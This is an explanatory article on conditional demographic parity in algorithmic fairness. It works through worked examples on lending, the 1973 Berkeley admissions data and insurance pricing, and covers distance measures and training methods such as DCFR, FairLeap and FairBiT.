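# Conditional demographic parity: equal distributions, equal means and the regression test

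## Comparing groups after allowing for legitimate differences

Conditional demographic parity is a fairness criterion for systems that decide about people, such as a bank's lending model, an insurer's pricing formula or a university's admissions process. A system meets it when people who are alike in the respects that may legitimately count face the same outcomes whatever their race, sex or other protected group. A bank that lends more readily to high earners can meet the criterion even if men earn more than women, as long as it lends equally readily to men and women with the same income. Statisticians were applying the idea to university admissions by 1975. Computer scientists took it up in 2011 to train decision-making software on historical records without copying the discrimination in them.

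Conditional demographic parity refines a simpler criterion, demographic parity, which requires the outcome to have the same distribution in every group. The same share of each group must receive each possible result, and the comparison ignores everything else about the people. *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport* (Ghassemi, Mishler and colleagues, 2024) calls demographic parity arguably the most widely studied fairness criterion, and gives an invented example of a bank that satisfies it but still looks unfair.

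### A bank with equal approval rates

| Income level | Men approved | Women approved | Share of male applicants | Share of female applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 60% | 10% | 60% |
| Medium | 60% | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Low | 40% | 20% | 60% | 10% |
| Overall | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

The protected attribute (A) is the characteristic whose groups we compare, which here is sex. The outcome (Y) is what the system gives a person, which here is a yes or a no but could also be a score, a price or a wage. The legitimate covariate (L) is a characteristic that may explain differences in outcome, which here is income level. A stratum is all the people who share one value of L, such as all medium-income applicants.

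The overall rates are averages over the strata, weighted by the share of applicants in each. High earners make up 10% of the male applicants and the bank approves 80% of them, which adds 8 points to the men's rate. Medium earners add 18 points (30% of 60) and low earners 24 (60% of 40), for a total of 50%. For women, the same sum is 36 + 12 + 2, which is also 50%. Yet at every income level the bank's approval rate is 20 points lower for women than for men. The women earn far more than the men, and their higher incomes exactly offset the lower approval rates. Had the bank applied the men's approval rates to the women's incomes, it would have approved 70% of the women.

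The table alone does not show whether the bank discriminates. Ghassemi and colleagues conclude that it does only on the condition that applicants within an income level are equally qualified. If the women in each income band had more debt, for example, that might legitimately explain part of the 20-point difference, and debt would then also be a candidate for L. Who gets to decide what belongs in L is a separate and contentious question.

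### Berkeley's graduate admissions in 1973

Real data can show the opposite pattern, a large overall gap that shrinks or changes sign within strata. The best-known case is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell, 1975) analyzed 12,763 applications for the fall of 1973. The university admitted about 44% of the 8,442 men and 35% of the 4,321 women. If both sexes had been equally likely to get in, it would have admitted 277 more women. A shortfall that large would almost never arise by chance.

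Departments made most of the admissions decisions at Berkeley, so the next step was to find the departments responsible. Sixteen of the 101 had no female applicants or turned nobody away. Of the other 85, four showed a statistically significant bias against women, with a combined shortfall of 26 women, and six showed a significant bias against men, with a shortfall of 64 men. The most extreme result against women would occur by chance 69 times in 100,000 in a single department, but the chance of finding at least one result that extreme among 85 departments was about 57 in 1,000.

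The shortfall of 277 women arose from where people applied. Women made up almost two-thirds of the applicants to English and 2% of those to mechanical engineering, and in general they applied more than men did to departments that were hard for anyone to enter. Bickel and colleagues therefore calculated the expected number of women admitted to each department by multiplying its number of female applicants by its admission rate for both sexes together, then added up the results. Berkeley admitted 1,493 women, 60 more than the expected total of about 1,433. Chance would produce a difference at least that large, in either direction, about three times in 1,000. In the previous four years, the difference ranged from four fewer women than expected to 25 more, small enough to be due to chance.

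Figures for six of the majors illustrate the mechanism. *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* (Freedman, Pisani and Purves, 1998) gives the admission rates below, and *Gender Bias in Berkeley Grad School Admissions*, a page of DePaul University course notes, gives the numbers of women.

| Major | Applicants | Women among them | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 933 | 108 | 62% | 82% |
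| B | 585 | 25 | 63% | 68% |
| C | 918 | 593 | 37% | 34% |
| D | 792 | 375 | 33% | 35% |
| E | 584 | 393 | 28% | 24% |
| F | 714 | 341 | 6% | 7% |

Across the six majors, about 45% of men and 30% of women got in. But half of the men had applied to A or B, the two majors that were easy to get into, compared with 7% of the women. To adjust for this, Freedman and colleagues averaged each sex's admission rates across the majors, weighting each major by its number of applicants of both sexes. The average was 39% for men and 43% for women. Without major A, to which 108 women applied, the women's four-point advantage almost disappears. The evidence that the overall gap was misleading is therefore much stronger than the evidence that Berkeley favored women.

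Bickel and colleagues' result assumes that the men and women applying to a given field were equally qualified. They could not check this assumption, and they thought it plainly false in its widest sense because schools had not prepared girls and boys equally in mathematics. The less mathematical departments tended to be more crowded. They cleared the admissions committees of bias, on the whole, but not the schooling that had steered women toward crowded and poorly funded fields. Treating department as a legitimate difference limits the inquiry to what happened after people applied.

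### Why neither criterion implies the other

Berkeley's departments did not treat men and women perfectly equally, so a cleaner example is a pair of departments that Bickel and colleagues made up, "machismatics" and "social warfare". Machismatics receives applications from 400 men and 200 women and admits half of each group. Social warfare receives applications from 150 men and 450 women and admits a third of each group. Admission rates are equal within each department, so demographic parity holds exactly given the department. But the university as a whole admits 45% of the men and 38% of the women, so overall demographic parity fails.

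The invented bank satisfies demographic parity but violates the conditional criterion, and the invented university does the reverse. Ritov, Sun and Zhao (2017), in *On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning*, describe the two as "generally incomparable". An auditor who establishes one therefore cannot be certain whether the other holds. If the groups have the same mix of legitimate covariates, however, equal treatment within every stratum does produce equal outcomes overall. Even then, equal outcomes overall do not imply equal treatment within every stratum, because an advantage for women in one stratum can offset a disadvantage in another.

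Opposite gaps can also cancel out in a comparison that allows for L. Suppose that machismatics admits 250 men and 50 women, and social warfare admits 200 women and no men. Machismatics is now 50 women short and social warfare has 50 too many, so the method that gave Berkeley a surplus of 60 gives this university a difference of zero. Bickel and colleagues raised this problem and defended their measure only for someone who wants a single figure for the whole campus. One remedy is to measure unfairness by the average absolute gap across strata, as Xu, Cui and colleagues (2020) do in *Algorithmic Decision Making with Conditional Fairness*. That average is about 41 percentage points in this example, but it doesn't show which group did worse.

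### From explainable discrimination to conditional parity

Early work on discrimination-free software aimed at demographic parity. In *Handling Conditional Discrimination* (2011), Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders objected that this overcorrects. In the census extract they used, women worked 36.4 hours a week on average and men 42.4, and men had much higher incomes. Software that assigned both sexes the same average income would give men lower incomes than women for the same hours.

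They proposed splitting the total gap between the groups into an explainable part and a "bad" part, and removing only the bad part. The explainable part is the gap that would remain if each stratum accepted both groups at the same rate. In their example, 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to a university, where 80% of the women choose medicine and 80% of the men choose computer science. Medicine accepts 25% of men and 15% of women, and computer science accepts 45% of men and 35% of women. Overall, the university accepts 41% of men and 19% of women, a gap of 22 points. If each program instead accepted everyone at the rate halfway between its rates for men and women, 20% in medicine and 40% in computer science, the university would accept 36% of men and 24% of women. So 12 points of the gap are explainable and 10 are bad, which matches the 10-point gap inside each program.

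The split depends on the choice of common rate. If each program's actual acceptance rate is used instead, 17% for medicine and 43% for computer science, the explainable part grows to 15.6 points and the bad part shrinks to 6.4. Žliobaitė and colleagues rejected this alternative because bias against medicine's many female applicants had helped lower its rate. Using that rate as the standard would replace discrimination against women with discrimination against the program they prefer. In the bank example above, their method splits the total gap of zero into a 20-point lead for women that income explains and a 20-point disadvantage that it does not.

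*Quantifying explainable discrimination and removing illegal discrimination in automated decision making* (2013), by the same three researchers, uses a job candidate's level of education as the example of an acceptable explanation. Both papers allow for more than one explanatory attribute. The word "legitimate" came into use through work on bail. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) defined "conditional statistical parity" as equal detention rates across races after controlling for a limited set of "legitimate" risk factors. For example, judges would detain black and white defendants with the same number of prior convictions equally often. They saw this as an improvement on withholding race from the software, because most features that seem legitimate correlate at least partly with race, so the software would still receive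 some information about it. Under this definition, overall detention rates may still differ by race if prior convictions do.

The same year, Ritov and colleagues generalized the idea to outcomes of any kind. Their definition requires the whole distribution of the outcome to be the same in every group once the covariates are fixed. Demographic parity is the special case with no covariates. Equalized odds, another common criterion, is the case in which the covariate is the true result the system is meant to predict, such as whether a borrower repays.

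### Distributions, averages and regression coefficients

Corbett-Davies and colleagues wrote their definition in terms of averages, while Ritov and colleagues wrote theirs in terms of distributions. The difference hardly matters for a yes-or-no decision. A distribution describes which values occur and how often, and when the only values are yes and no, the approval rate is enough to determine it. If the bank approves 40% of a group, it turns down the other 60%.

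Prices, wages and loan amounts can have the same average in two groups but different distributions. Suppose that, within one stratum, an insurer charges every man $500, half of the women $400 and the other half $600. Both sexes pay $500 on average, but no woman pays the same price as a man, and half of the women pay more. An average taken only over people who share certain characteristics is a conditional mean. The conditional mean gap is the difference between two groups' averages within one stratum. It is zero for this insurer and 20 percentage points at each of the bank's income levels. Ghassemi and colleagues point out that many of the methods computer scientists have built for numerical outcomes equalize only averages. Those methods would leave the insurer's prices unchanged.

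Regression is the usual way to summarize the gaps across many strata as a single number. It finds the best formula for predicting the outcome as a sum of contributions from several characteristics. The coefficient on a characteristic is how much the prediction changes when that characteristic changes and the others in the formula stay the same. The bank's decisions exactly fit a formula that starts at 80%, subtracts 20 points for a medium income or 40 for a low one, and subtracts another 20 if the applicant is a woman. The coefficient on being a woman is therefore minus 20 points. If the analyst leaves income out of the formula, this coefficient becomes zero, because both sexes have an overall rate of 50%.

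The bank is an unusually easy case because its gap is the same in every stratum. Berkeley's gaps ranged from 20 points in women's favor to 4 points against them, and a single regression coefficient averages these gaps using weights that the regression determines. A regression on the six majors shows women ahead by just under 2 points, compared with 4 points under Freedman and colleagues' weights, because it gives less weight to major A, which had so few women.

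Conditional demographic parity has two versions. The strict version requires the outcome to have the same distribution in every group within each stratum. The mean-based relaxation requires only that the groups' average outcomes be equal, either within each stratum or in some average across the strata.

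## What the strict criterion requires

Take again the insurer that charges every man in a stratum $500, half of the women $400 and the other half $600. It satisfies the mean-based relaxation in that stratum but violates the strict criterion, which is a statement of conditional independence: Y is independent of A given L, or Y ⊥ A | L in statisticians' notation. Once someone knows a customer's legitimate covariates, learning the customer's group does not help them predict the outcome. For any groups a and b, any value l of the legitimate covariates and any set S of possible outcomes,

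P(Y in S | A = a, L = l) = P(Y in S | A = b, L = l).

The left side is the share of group a in stratum l whose outcomes fall in S, and the right side is the same share for group b. S could be "exactly $500", "between $450 and $550" or "more than $550". Independence is symmetric, so the outcome must not help anyone predict the group either. The insurer fails this requirement because, within the stratum, a customer's price reveals the customer's sex.

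### Equivalent statements

To check that two groups have the same distribution of outcomes, it is enough to compare them at every cutoff. A cumulative distribution gives, for each cutoff, the share of people whose outcome is no higher than that cutoff. *Fair Regression* (Agarwal, Dudík and Wu, 2019) uses this function to restate demographic parity, and the same reasoning applies within each stratum. If two groups have the same cumulative distribution, they also have the same share in every interval. For example, the share paying more than $400 but no more than $600 is the share paying up to $600 minus the share paying up to $400. The shares in intervals then determine the share in any other set of outcomes.

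The share above a cutoff is 100% minus the cumulative share, so the strict criterion also means equal pass rates at every cutoff. This matters when a score feeds into a later decision. If a credit score satisfies the strict criterion, approval rates within each stratum will be the same for every group whether a lender approves everyone above 600 or everyone above 700. Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Fair Classification*, call the version without covariates "strong demographic parity" and point out that equal pass rates at one cutoff do not guarantee equal pass rates at another.

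Constantinou and Dawid (2015) prove in *Extended Conditional Independence and Applications in Causal Inference* that the criterion is also equivalent to every bounded function of the outcome having the same average in each group within a stratum. A bounded function is any rule that turns outcomes into numbers between fixed limits. For example, one gives 1 to outcomes above a cutoff and 0 to the rest. Its average is the pass rate, so equal averages for all bounded functions include equal pass rates at all cutoffs. Conversely, if the groups have the same distribution of outcomes, any average calculated from those outcomes is also the same. If prices have an upper limit, the price itself is a bounded function, and it is the only one the mean-based relaxation checks. Another is the squared difference from $500, which averages zero for the insurer's male customers and 10,000 for its female customers.

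An outcome that meets the strict criterion therefore still meets it after any further processing, as Ritov and colleagues note. If the insurer's prices met it, they would still do so after the insurer rounded them, taxed them or sorted them into bands, provided that it used the same rule for both sexes. Equal means stay equal after a percentage tax, but not after every such change. If the insurer adds a $50 surcharge to prices above $550, the women's average rises from $500 to $525 while the men's stays at $500.

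### Yes-or-no decisions

When the outcome is yes or no, equal approval rates in every stratum are enough to satisfy the strict criterion. If approval is coded as 1 and refusal as 0, and p is a group's approval rate in a stratum, the average of any function g of the outcome for that group and stratum is p × g(1) + (1 − p) × g(0). Groups with the same p therefore have the same average.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues could therefore define conditional parity for bail decisions using averages without weakening it. Their definition also covers rules that give each defendant a probability of detention. Whether such a rule satisfies the strict criterion can depend on whether Y is the decision or the probability. Suppose that, within a stratum, a rule gives every white defendant a 50% chance of detention, but gives half of the black defendants a 20% chance and the other half an 80% chance. The expected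 detention rate is 50% for both groups, so the decisions satisfy the strict criterion, but the probabilities do not because their distributions differ.

Charpentier (2022), in *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models*, calls equality of distributions "strong" demographic parity and equality of means "weak". Strong parity implies weak parity, but the reverse holds only for yes-or-no outcomes. With three possible outcomes, groups can have equal means but different distributions, as the insurer's three prices show.

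### Measuring the distance between two distributions

The insurer's prices look different at different cutoffs:

| Cutoff | Men paying more | Women paying more |
|---|---|---|
| $350 | 100% | 100% |
| $450 | 100% | 50% |
| $550 | 0% | 50% |
| $650 | 0% | 0% |

An auditor who checked only how many customers pay more than $450 would conclude that the insurer overcharges men, but with a cutoff of $550 would conclude that it overcharges women.

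The Wasserstein distance summarizes such differences in a single number. Here, it is the smallest average change per woman that would give the women's prices the same distribution as the men's. When outcomes are single numbers, matching people at the same percentile of each group minimizes this change, as Wang, Zhang and Wong (2026) explain in *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity*. The lower half of the women's prices must rise from $400 to $500 and the upper half must fall from $600 to $500, so every price moves by $100 and the distance is $100.

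The same figure can be calculated from the cutoffs. Jiang and colleagues prove that, for scores between 0 and 1, the Wasserstein distance is the average gap in pass rates over all cutoffs. For prices in dollars, the equivalent calculation multiplies each gap by the width of the range of cutoffs where it holds, then adds the results. Between $400 and $500, the share of men paying more than the cutoff is 50 points higher, which contributes 50% of $100, or $50. Between $500 and $600, the women's share is 50 points higher, which contributes another $50, for a total of $100. The difference in means adds the same two amounts with opposite signs, so it is zero. The Wasserstein distance is zero only if the distributions are identical, so the strict criterion requires a distance of zero in every stratum.

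This is the most common form of the distance, and other forms give more weight to large differences. If 80% of the women paid $500, 10% paid $400 and 10% paid $600, the average change would be only $20. Wang and colleagues also use the root-mean-square change, which would be about $45, and the largest change at any percentile, which would still be $100. The largest change suits an auditor who worries about a badly treated minority within a group. Some researchers also use Wasserstein distances when training models.

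### Strata that contain only one group

The strict criterion compares groups within a stratum, so it cannot apply to a stratum that contains only one group. Ghassemi and colleagues therefore define it only on the common support, the values of L that occur in both groups. Outside the common support, a system can treat people in any way without violating the criterion.

The criterion compares groups only within strata that contain both, which can leave out many people. Suppose an employer pays its cleaners, all women, $15 an hour and its porters, all men, $20. If L is the job title, no stratum contains both sexes, so the employer satisfies the criterion whatever it pays. A claim that a system satisfies the strict criterion therefore means little without the share of each group that the comparison covers.

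Finely graded covariates cause a related problem. Men and women may have incomes across the same range, yet a data set may contain no man and woman with exactly the same income. Ghassemi and colleagues note that the common support in the data is then empty even if the groups overlap in the population. Their remedy is to sort such covariates into bands, but this changes the criterion. If the men in a $50,000 to $60,000 band mostly earn close to $60,000 and the women close to $50,000, a lender that bases loan amounts on exact income will lend the men more, and the band will show a disparity. They also suggest a smoother definition that compares people at nearby values of L, but they do not develop it.

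### Approximate versions

Exact equality is too much to expect of real outcomes, so Ritov and colleagues define a version with a tolerance, ε. The auditor chooses a distance measure for distributions, and no two groups' distributions within a stratum may be further apart than ε. Wang and colleagues set the same kind of tolerance on the Wasserstein distance, though without covariates. By the Wasserstein distance, the insurer would pass in our stratum with a tolerance of $100 but fail with one of $99.

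The choice of distance can change which of two insurers appears further from parity. Another option is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two groups' pass rates at any cutoff. Agarwal and colleagues use a similar measure, which compares each group with the population as a whole. The first insurer's largest gap is 50 points. A second insurer charges every man $500 and every woman $501. Its Wasserstein distance is $1, but at a cutoff of $500.50 every woman pays more and no man does, so its largest gap is 100 points, the maximum. The Wasserstein distance seems the better guide here, since few people would object more to a $1 difference than to a $100 one. But if the outcome were a score that a lender would later compare with a cutoff, a one-point difference could decide who gets a loan.

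*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) describes an approximate version based on ratios. For every outcome in every stratum, the probability in one group divided by the probability in the other must lie between τ and 1/τ, so a τ of 0.8 allows ratios from 0.8 to 1.25. The threshold corresponds to the adverse impact ratio in US employment law, where a common rule of thumb is that each group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's.

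Applying the band to every outcome makes it much stricter than the four-fifths rule. If a bank approves 95% of men and 90% of women in some stratum, the ratio of approval rates is about 0.95, well inside the band. But the bank refuses 10% of women and 5% of men, a ratio of 2 to 1, so it fails. Both of the insurers above fail for any τ, however close their prices are, because each charges men a price that no woman pays. Huang and Hooker consider this outcome-by-outcome condition generally impossible to test with finite data, and their audits compare average prices.

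### Blindness, similar treatment and causation

Leaving A out of the model, known as fairness through unawareness, does not ensure that the strict criterion holds, though people often confuse the two. Suppose that L is a driver's accident record, and that an insurer also uses zip codes. Among drivers with the same record, it charges $600 in the north of a city and $400 in the south. If 80% of the black drivers and 20% of the white drivers live in the north, the black drivers pay $560 on average and the white drivers $440. These prices violate the strict criterion even though the insurer's formula does not use race. Charpentier argues that removing race from the data altogether would only make the disparity harder to find and correct.

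A blind model always satisfies the strict criterion when L contains everything the model uses. If the auditor added zip code to L, each stratum would have a single price and the insurer would pass without changing anything. Ritov and colleagues call the criterion vacuous when L includes such stand-ins for the protected attribute. A model that uses A can also satisfy the criterion. The insurer could start from its zip code prices and use race to adjust them until the two distributions matched.

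The criterion also differs from individual fairness, the principle that a system should treat similar people similarly, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues formalized in 2012. Applying that principle requires a measure of similarity, which Dwork and colleagues suggested a regulator or civil rights organizations might set. The strict criterion compares groups rather than pairs of people. If an insurer charged $600 to drivers born on odd dates and $400 to those born on even dates, men and women would face the same distribution of prices, but two otherwise identical drivers could pay prices $200 apart. Prices that rise smoothly with annual mileage treat similar drivers similarly, but they violate the strict criterion if mileage is not in L and men drive more than women in the same stratum.

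Finally, the criterion describes a pattern in the outcomes, not whether A affects them. Judges in a 1996 employment case asked whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race or sex and everything else had been the same. Answering that question requires a causal model of how a person's characteristics and outcomes arise. The hypothetical change may also alter other characteristics that depend on race or sex, so it may be impossible to hold everything else fixed.

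An employer can satisfy the strict criterion even though sex directly affects pay. It might promote women only if they are more able than the men it promotes, and then pay senior women less than equally able senior men. These two unfair practices could offset each other exactly, so that senior men and women have the same distribution of pay. With seniority as L, the criterion would hold among senior staff, but each senior woman would earn more if she were a man of the same ability. A violation does not prove a causal effect either. Members of an ethnic group may live mostly in a city with expensive car repairs because their ancestors settled there, and so pay more for insurance. Their ethnicity need not have affected either their addresses or their prices.

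## Why useful models rarely satisfy the strict criterion

A model that calculates outcomes from the legitimate covariates alone, by a fixed formula, satisfies the strict criterion. Everyone in a stratum has the same value of L, so everyone in it gets the same outcome. An insurer that sets prices only from accident records meets the criterion given accident record, even if men's and women's records differ greatly. But drivers with the same record differ in other ways that affect what they will cost the insurer. If the insurer's formula also uses one of those differences, its prices will usually violate the criterion.

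### One feature beyond the covariates

Let L be the accident record, and let W be an extra feature, annual mileage. Suppose that, among drivers with a clean record, two groups have different shares in each mileage band:

| Annual mileage | Share of group a | Share of group b | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 30% | $300 |
| Medium | 20% | 50% | $400 |
| High | 30% | 20% | $600 |

Group a pays 150 + 80 + 180 = $410 on average, and group b pays 90 + 200 + 120 = $410. These prices satisfy the mean-based relaxation but not the strict criterion, since half of group a pays $300 but only 30% of group b does.

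With a fixed price list, the two groups have the same price distribution only if the insurer charges every driver in the stratum the same amount, which means ignoring mileage. If all three prices differ, 50% of one group and 30% of the other pay the low-mileage price, whatever the prices are. If the insurer merges two bands, the third keeps its own price, and the share of drivers paying it still differs between the groups because no band contains the same share of both.

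Equal means are much easier to arrange. Call the three prices p₁, p₂ and p₃. The averages are equal when

0.5p₁ + 0.2p₂ + 0.3p₃ = 0.3p₁ + 0.5p₂ + 0.2p₃,

which simplifies to p₃ = 3p₂ − 2p₁. The insurer can choose the first two prices freely and calculate the third. Prices of $350, $420 and $560 also work, for example. With two groups, equal means impose one equation per stratum, however many values W has. Equal distributions impose an equation for every distinct price except the last, which follows because the shares add up to 100%. Those equations also concern the groups' shares in each band, which the insurer cannot change. It can only choose which bands to merge.

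Insurance pricing researchers often require only equal means. *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (Boonen, Fan and Quan, 2026) defines conditional demographic parity as equal average premiums given the permitted variables, so the prices in the table would satisfy it.

If W has the same distribution in both groups within every stratum, any formula based on L and W satisfies the strict criterion. A finely graded W can also allow exact parity when its distributions differ. Suppose that mileage ranges evenly from 0 to 20,000 in group a and from 10,000 to 30,000 in group b. Half of each group drives between 10,000 and 20,000 miles, so the insurer could charge those drivers $400 and everyone else $600. Both groups would then face the same distribution of prices, but the people who drive least would pay as much as those who drive most. If prices always rise with mileage, the groups' prices can have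 the same distribution only if their mileage does.

### The cost of exact parity

Suppose the prices in the table equal the expected claims in each mileage band and the groups are equally large. Any change to the prices then makes them less accurate. The typical error below is the root-mean-square difference between what drivers pay and what the insurer expects them to claim.

The simplest way to satisfy the criterion is to drop W and charge everyone $410. Low-mileage drivers then pay $110 too much and high-mileage drivers $190 too little, and the typical error is $118.

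Randomizing loses less accuracy in this example. The insurer could keep the prices of $300 and $600 for low and high mileage, and charge each medium-mileage driver $300 with probability two-thirds or $600 with probability one-third. In both groups, 63.3% of drivers would then pay $300 and the rest $600. The insurer would not need to know anyone's group, and medium-mileage drivers would still pay $400 on average. The typical error would fall to $84. But a lottery could make one driver pay $300 more than an identical driver, which many customers would consider unfair in itself. Randomizing also does not always help. If W had only two values, with different shares in the two groups, parity would require the same lottery for both values, so the price would again not depend on W.

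The most accurate remedy uses the protected attribute. The insurer ranks each group's drivers by their original price, then charges each driver the average of the two groups' prices at that driver's percentile. At the 40th percentile, group a's price is $300 and group b's is $400, so drivers there pay $350. At the 75th percentile, the prices are $600 and $400, so drivers pay $500. Because many drivers start with the same price, the insurer must break ties at random. Both groups end up with the same five prices in the same proportions, and the typical error is only $39. *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (Chzhen, Denis and colleagues, 2020) derived this adjustment for demographic parity without covariates and showed that it gives the most accurate predictions that satisfy the criterion.

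The adjustment makes price depend on group membership. Low-mileage drivers would pay $320 on average in group a and $300 in group b. The law may forbid this. Boonen and colleagues note that the EU's Gender Directive bans the use of gender in insurance pricing, and that many European insurers therefore do not collect it. Such an insurer cannot make the adjustment or easily check whether it needs one.

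### Adjusting outcomes within strata

In *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026) extended the percentile adjustment to strata. They tested it by predicting the first-year grades of Black and white students in a data set of about 21,000 US law students. Their covariate is underlying academic ability, which they estimate with a causal model and assume has the same distribution in both groups.

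The stratum-level adjustment raised the typical error by 5.4% relative to an unadjusted model and removed more than 99% of the disparity among students of equal estimated ability. A model using only estimated ability raised the error by 8.6%. Adjusting for demographic parity without covariates raised the error by 5.2% and left 9% of the conditional disparity. With a second method of estimating ability, the stratum-level adjustment raised the error by 0.2% but left 20% of the disparity. The disparity figures from the second method look unreliable, because the ability-only model, which satisfies the criterion by construction, appeared to have 40% of the original disparity.

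The loss of accuracy can be far larger. In simulated data where one feature almost completely determined the result and differed sharply between groups, the same adjustment multiplied the typical error by about 100. These figures measure error against the recorded results, as if those results were correct. Generali Lince and colleagues assume that systemic bias affects both students' coursework and their later grades. If so, some of the added error is a departure from biased records.

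Finely graded covariates create another problem. The method sorts them into bands, but wide bands group together people who are not alike, and narrow bands contain too few people to give reliable percentiles. Generali Lince and colleagues prove a limit that applies to any method, not just theirs. In the worst case, the mean squared difference between the estimated model and the best fair one shrinks only with the cube root of the sample size, so halving it takes eight times as much data.

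Another approach is to fit a separate model in each stratum and apply a method for demographic parity there. Xu and colleagues point out that this requires as many models as there are strata, each trained on little data, and that it is impossible if L is continuous. One data set described below has 1,885 people at nine levels of education, or about 209 per level on average. Even with separate models, using W still conflicts with equalizing the distributions within each stratum.

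### Settling for a smaller disparity

Developers who cannot accept the accuracy loss from exact parity can aim for partial parity. For the percentile adjustment, Generali Lince and colleagues prove that the best compromise is a weighted average of the original and adjusted predictions. An even blend leaves a quarter of the original disparity and causes a quarter of the full accuracy loss, both measured in squared units. The first half of the adjustment therefore removes much more disparity per unit of accuracy lost than the second half does.

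Wang and colleagues instead set a tolerance on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far people's outcomes must move to make two distributions match. They work without covariates, but the same reasoning applies within a stratum. For two groups and squared error, the best solution depends on which version of the distance is limited. In the mileage example, the groups' prices differ by $100 over 20% of percentiles and by $200 over another 10%. A tolerance of $100 on the largest difference would halve the $200 gaps and leave the $100 gaps unchanged. A tolerance on the root-mean-square difference would shrink every gap by the same percentage. A tolerance on the average difference would reduce every gap by the same dollar amount, eliminating any gap smaller than that amount.

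*Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* (2026) relaxes the criterion by requiring parity only at selected percentiles or cutoffs. The rationale is that full parity can distort predictions across the whole range when the disparity that matters is confined to one part of it. Selective parity reduces the loss of accuracy, but a lender that later moves its cutoff loses the parity guarantee.

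### Training against an adversary

A developer can also build the compromise into training by having the program minimize prediction error plus λ times a penalty for disparity. A larger λ puts more weight on fairness. The hard part is finding a penalty that measures conditional disparity and that the program can reduce in small steps.

DCFR, the "Derivable Conditional Fairness Regularizer" of Xu and colleagues, obtains its penalty from a competition between two neural networks. The main network turns a person's features into a list of numbers, Z, and calculates the outcome from Z. The second network, called the adversary, receives Z and L and produces a number h between 0 and 1, which is higher the more likely the person seems to belong to group 1. Its score is

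Q(h) = E[1(A = 1) P(A = 0 | L) h(Z, L)] − E[1(A = 0) P(A = 1 | L) h(Z, L)],

where E is an average over everyone and 1(A = 1) is 1 for members of group 1 and 0 for others. Each person's weight is the other group's share of the stratum. If group 1 makes up 30% of a stratum, its members have a weight of 0.7 and the others 0.3, so the two groups have the same total weight. An adversary that gives everyone in the stratum the same number therefore scores zero. It can score above zero only if Z reveals something about group membership that L does not. The penalty is the highest score that any adversary could reach. When it is zero, Z is independent of A given L, and so is any outcome calculated from Z.

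Training alternates between improving the main network and improving the adversary several times, with the other network held fixed. The program then fixes Z and fine-tunes only the part that calculates the outcome, stopping once accuracy has not improved for 20 rounds. In practice, Xu and colleagues replace the score with a squared version that is easier to optimize and never understates the penalty.

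They tested DCFR on yes-or-no predictions of income (14 strata), occupational prestige (7 strata) and reoffending (2 strata). They compared it with an earlier adversarial technique that they had adapted to use covariates. DCFR offered better combinations of accuracy and fairness, most clearly with 14 strata.

### How a small penalty can hide a large disparity

Ghassemi and colleagues found a weakness in DCFR by working out what its penalty equals when the adversary is as good as possible. Their Proposition 5.1 shows that the penalty is

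E[max(0, P(A = 1 | Z, L) − P(A = 1 | L))].

This is the average amount by which knowing Z raises the probability that someone belongs to group 1, counting decreases as zero. It measures how well outcomes predict groups, not how differently the system treats the groups.

Suppose there are no covariates, and a lender refuses everyone in a 1% minority and approves everyone else. Let group 1 be the minority, and let Z reveal only the decision. For the refused 1%, the probability of belonging to the minority rises from 0.01 to 1, an increase of 0.99. For everyone else it falls to zero, but the penalty includes only increases. The penalty is therefore 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.01, even though the approval rates differ by 100 percentage points.

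For decisions like this, the penalty equals q(1 − q) times the gap, where q is one group's share of the applicants. With two equally large groups, a penalty of 0.01 would correspond to a gap of only 4 points. A developer could choose a larger λ to allow for a small minority, but the same λ applies to every stratum, and the balance of groups often varies between strata. DCFR therefore penalizes a given gap less in strata where one group is rarer. In the Berkeley data, women made up 25 of the 585 applicants to major B and 375 of the 792 applicants to major D, so the same gap in admission rates would add about six times as much to the penalty per applicant in D as in B.

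When outcomes are numerical, such as prices, large differences are also possible unless the penalty is exactly zero. The penalty applies to Z, but the outcome is a function of Z, and a steep enough function can turn a slight difference in Z into a large difference in prices.

### Penalizing the distance between distributions

Ghassemi and colleagues propose two methods, FairLeap and FairBiT, that directly penalize the distances between the groups' outcomes. Both need to know each person's group during training, but not when the finished model makes a decision. DCFR, the method of Xu and colleagues, needs this information at decision time in its standard form. It can work without it, but is then somewhat less accurate.

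FairLeap calculates the Wasserstein distance between the groups within each stratum, then averages the results using one of three sets of weights chosen by the developer. In the bank example from the beginning of the report, 60% of the women and 10% of the men have high incomes, while 10% of the women and 60% of the men have low incomes. Suppose that ten times as many women as men apply, and that approval rates differ only among low earners, by 20 percentage points.

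| Weight given to each stratum | Weight of low-income stratum | Average disparity |
|---|---|---|
| Its share of all applicants | 14.5% | 2.9 points |
| The average of its shares of men and of women | 35% | 7 points |
| The same for every stratum | 33.3% | 6.7 points |

Weighting by all applicants makes the disparity look small, even though it affects 60% of the men. Weighting by the average of the two groups' shares keeps the larger group from dominating. Weighting all strata equally gives a rare stratum as much influence as a common one, which protects people in unusual positions but also magnifies chance differences among them.

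FairBiT uses a single distance for covariates and outcomes. It matches members of one group with members of the other to minimize a total, to which each match adds the squared difference in outcomes plus C times the squared difference in covariates. The developer sets C high enough that a match between strata adds more than a match within one. The distance is called "bi-causal" because a further rule prevents outcomes from affecting which strata are matched. If the groups have the same mix of covariates, every match is within a stratum, and the penalty is the average squared Wasserstein distance, weighted by each stratum's share of people.

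When the groups have different mixes, FairBiT has to match some people across strata. At the bank, only half of the women could have a match at their own income level. For the other half, the penalty includes differences in outcome between high and low earners, which the criterion allows. FairBiT can therefore push a model to use L itself less. FairLeap avoids this problem by comparing people only within strata.

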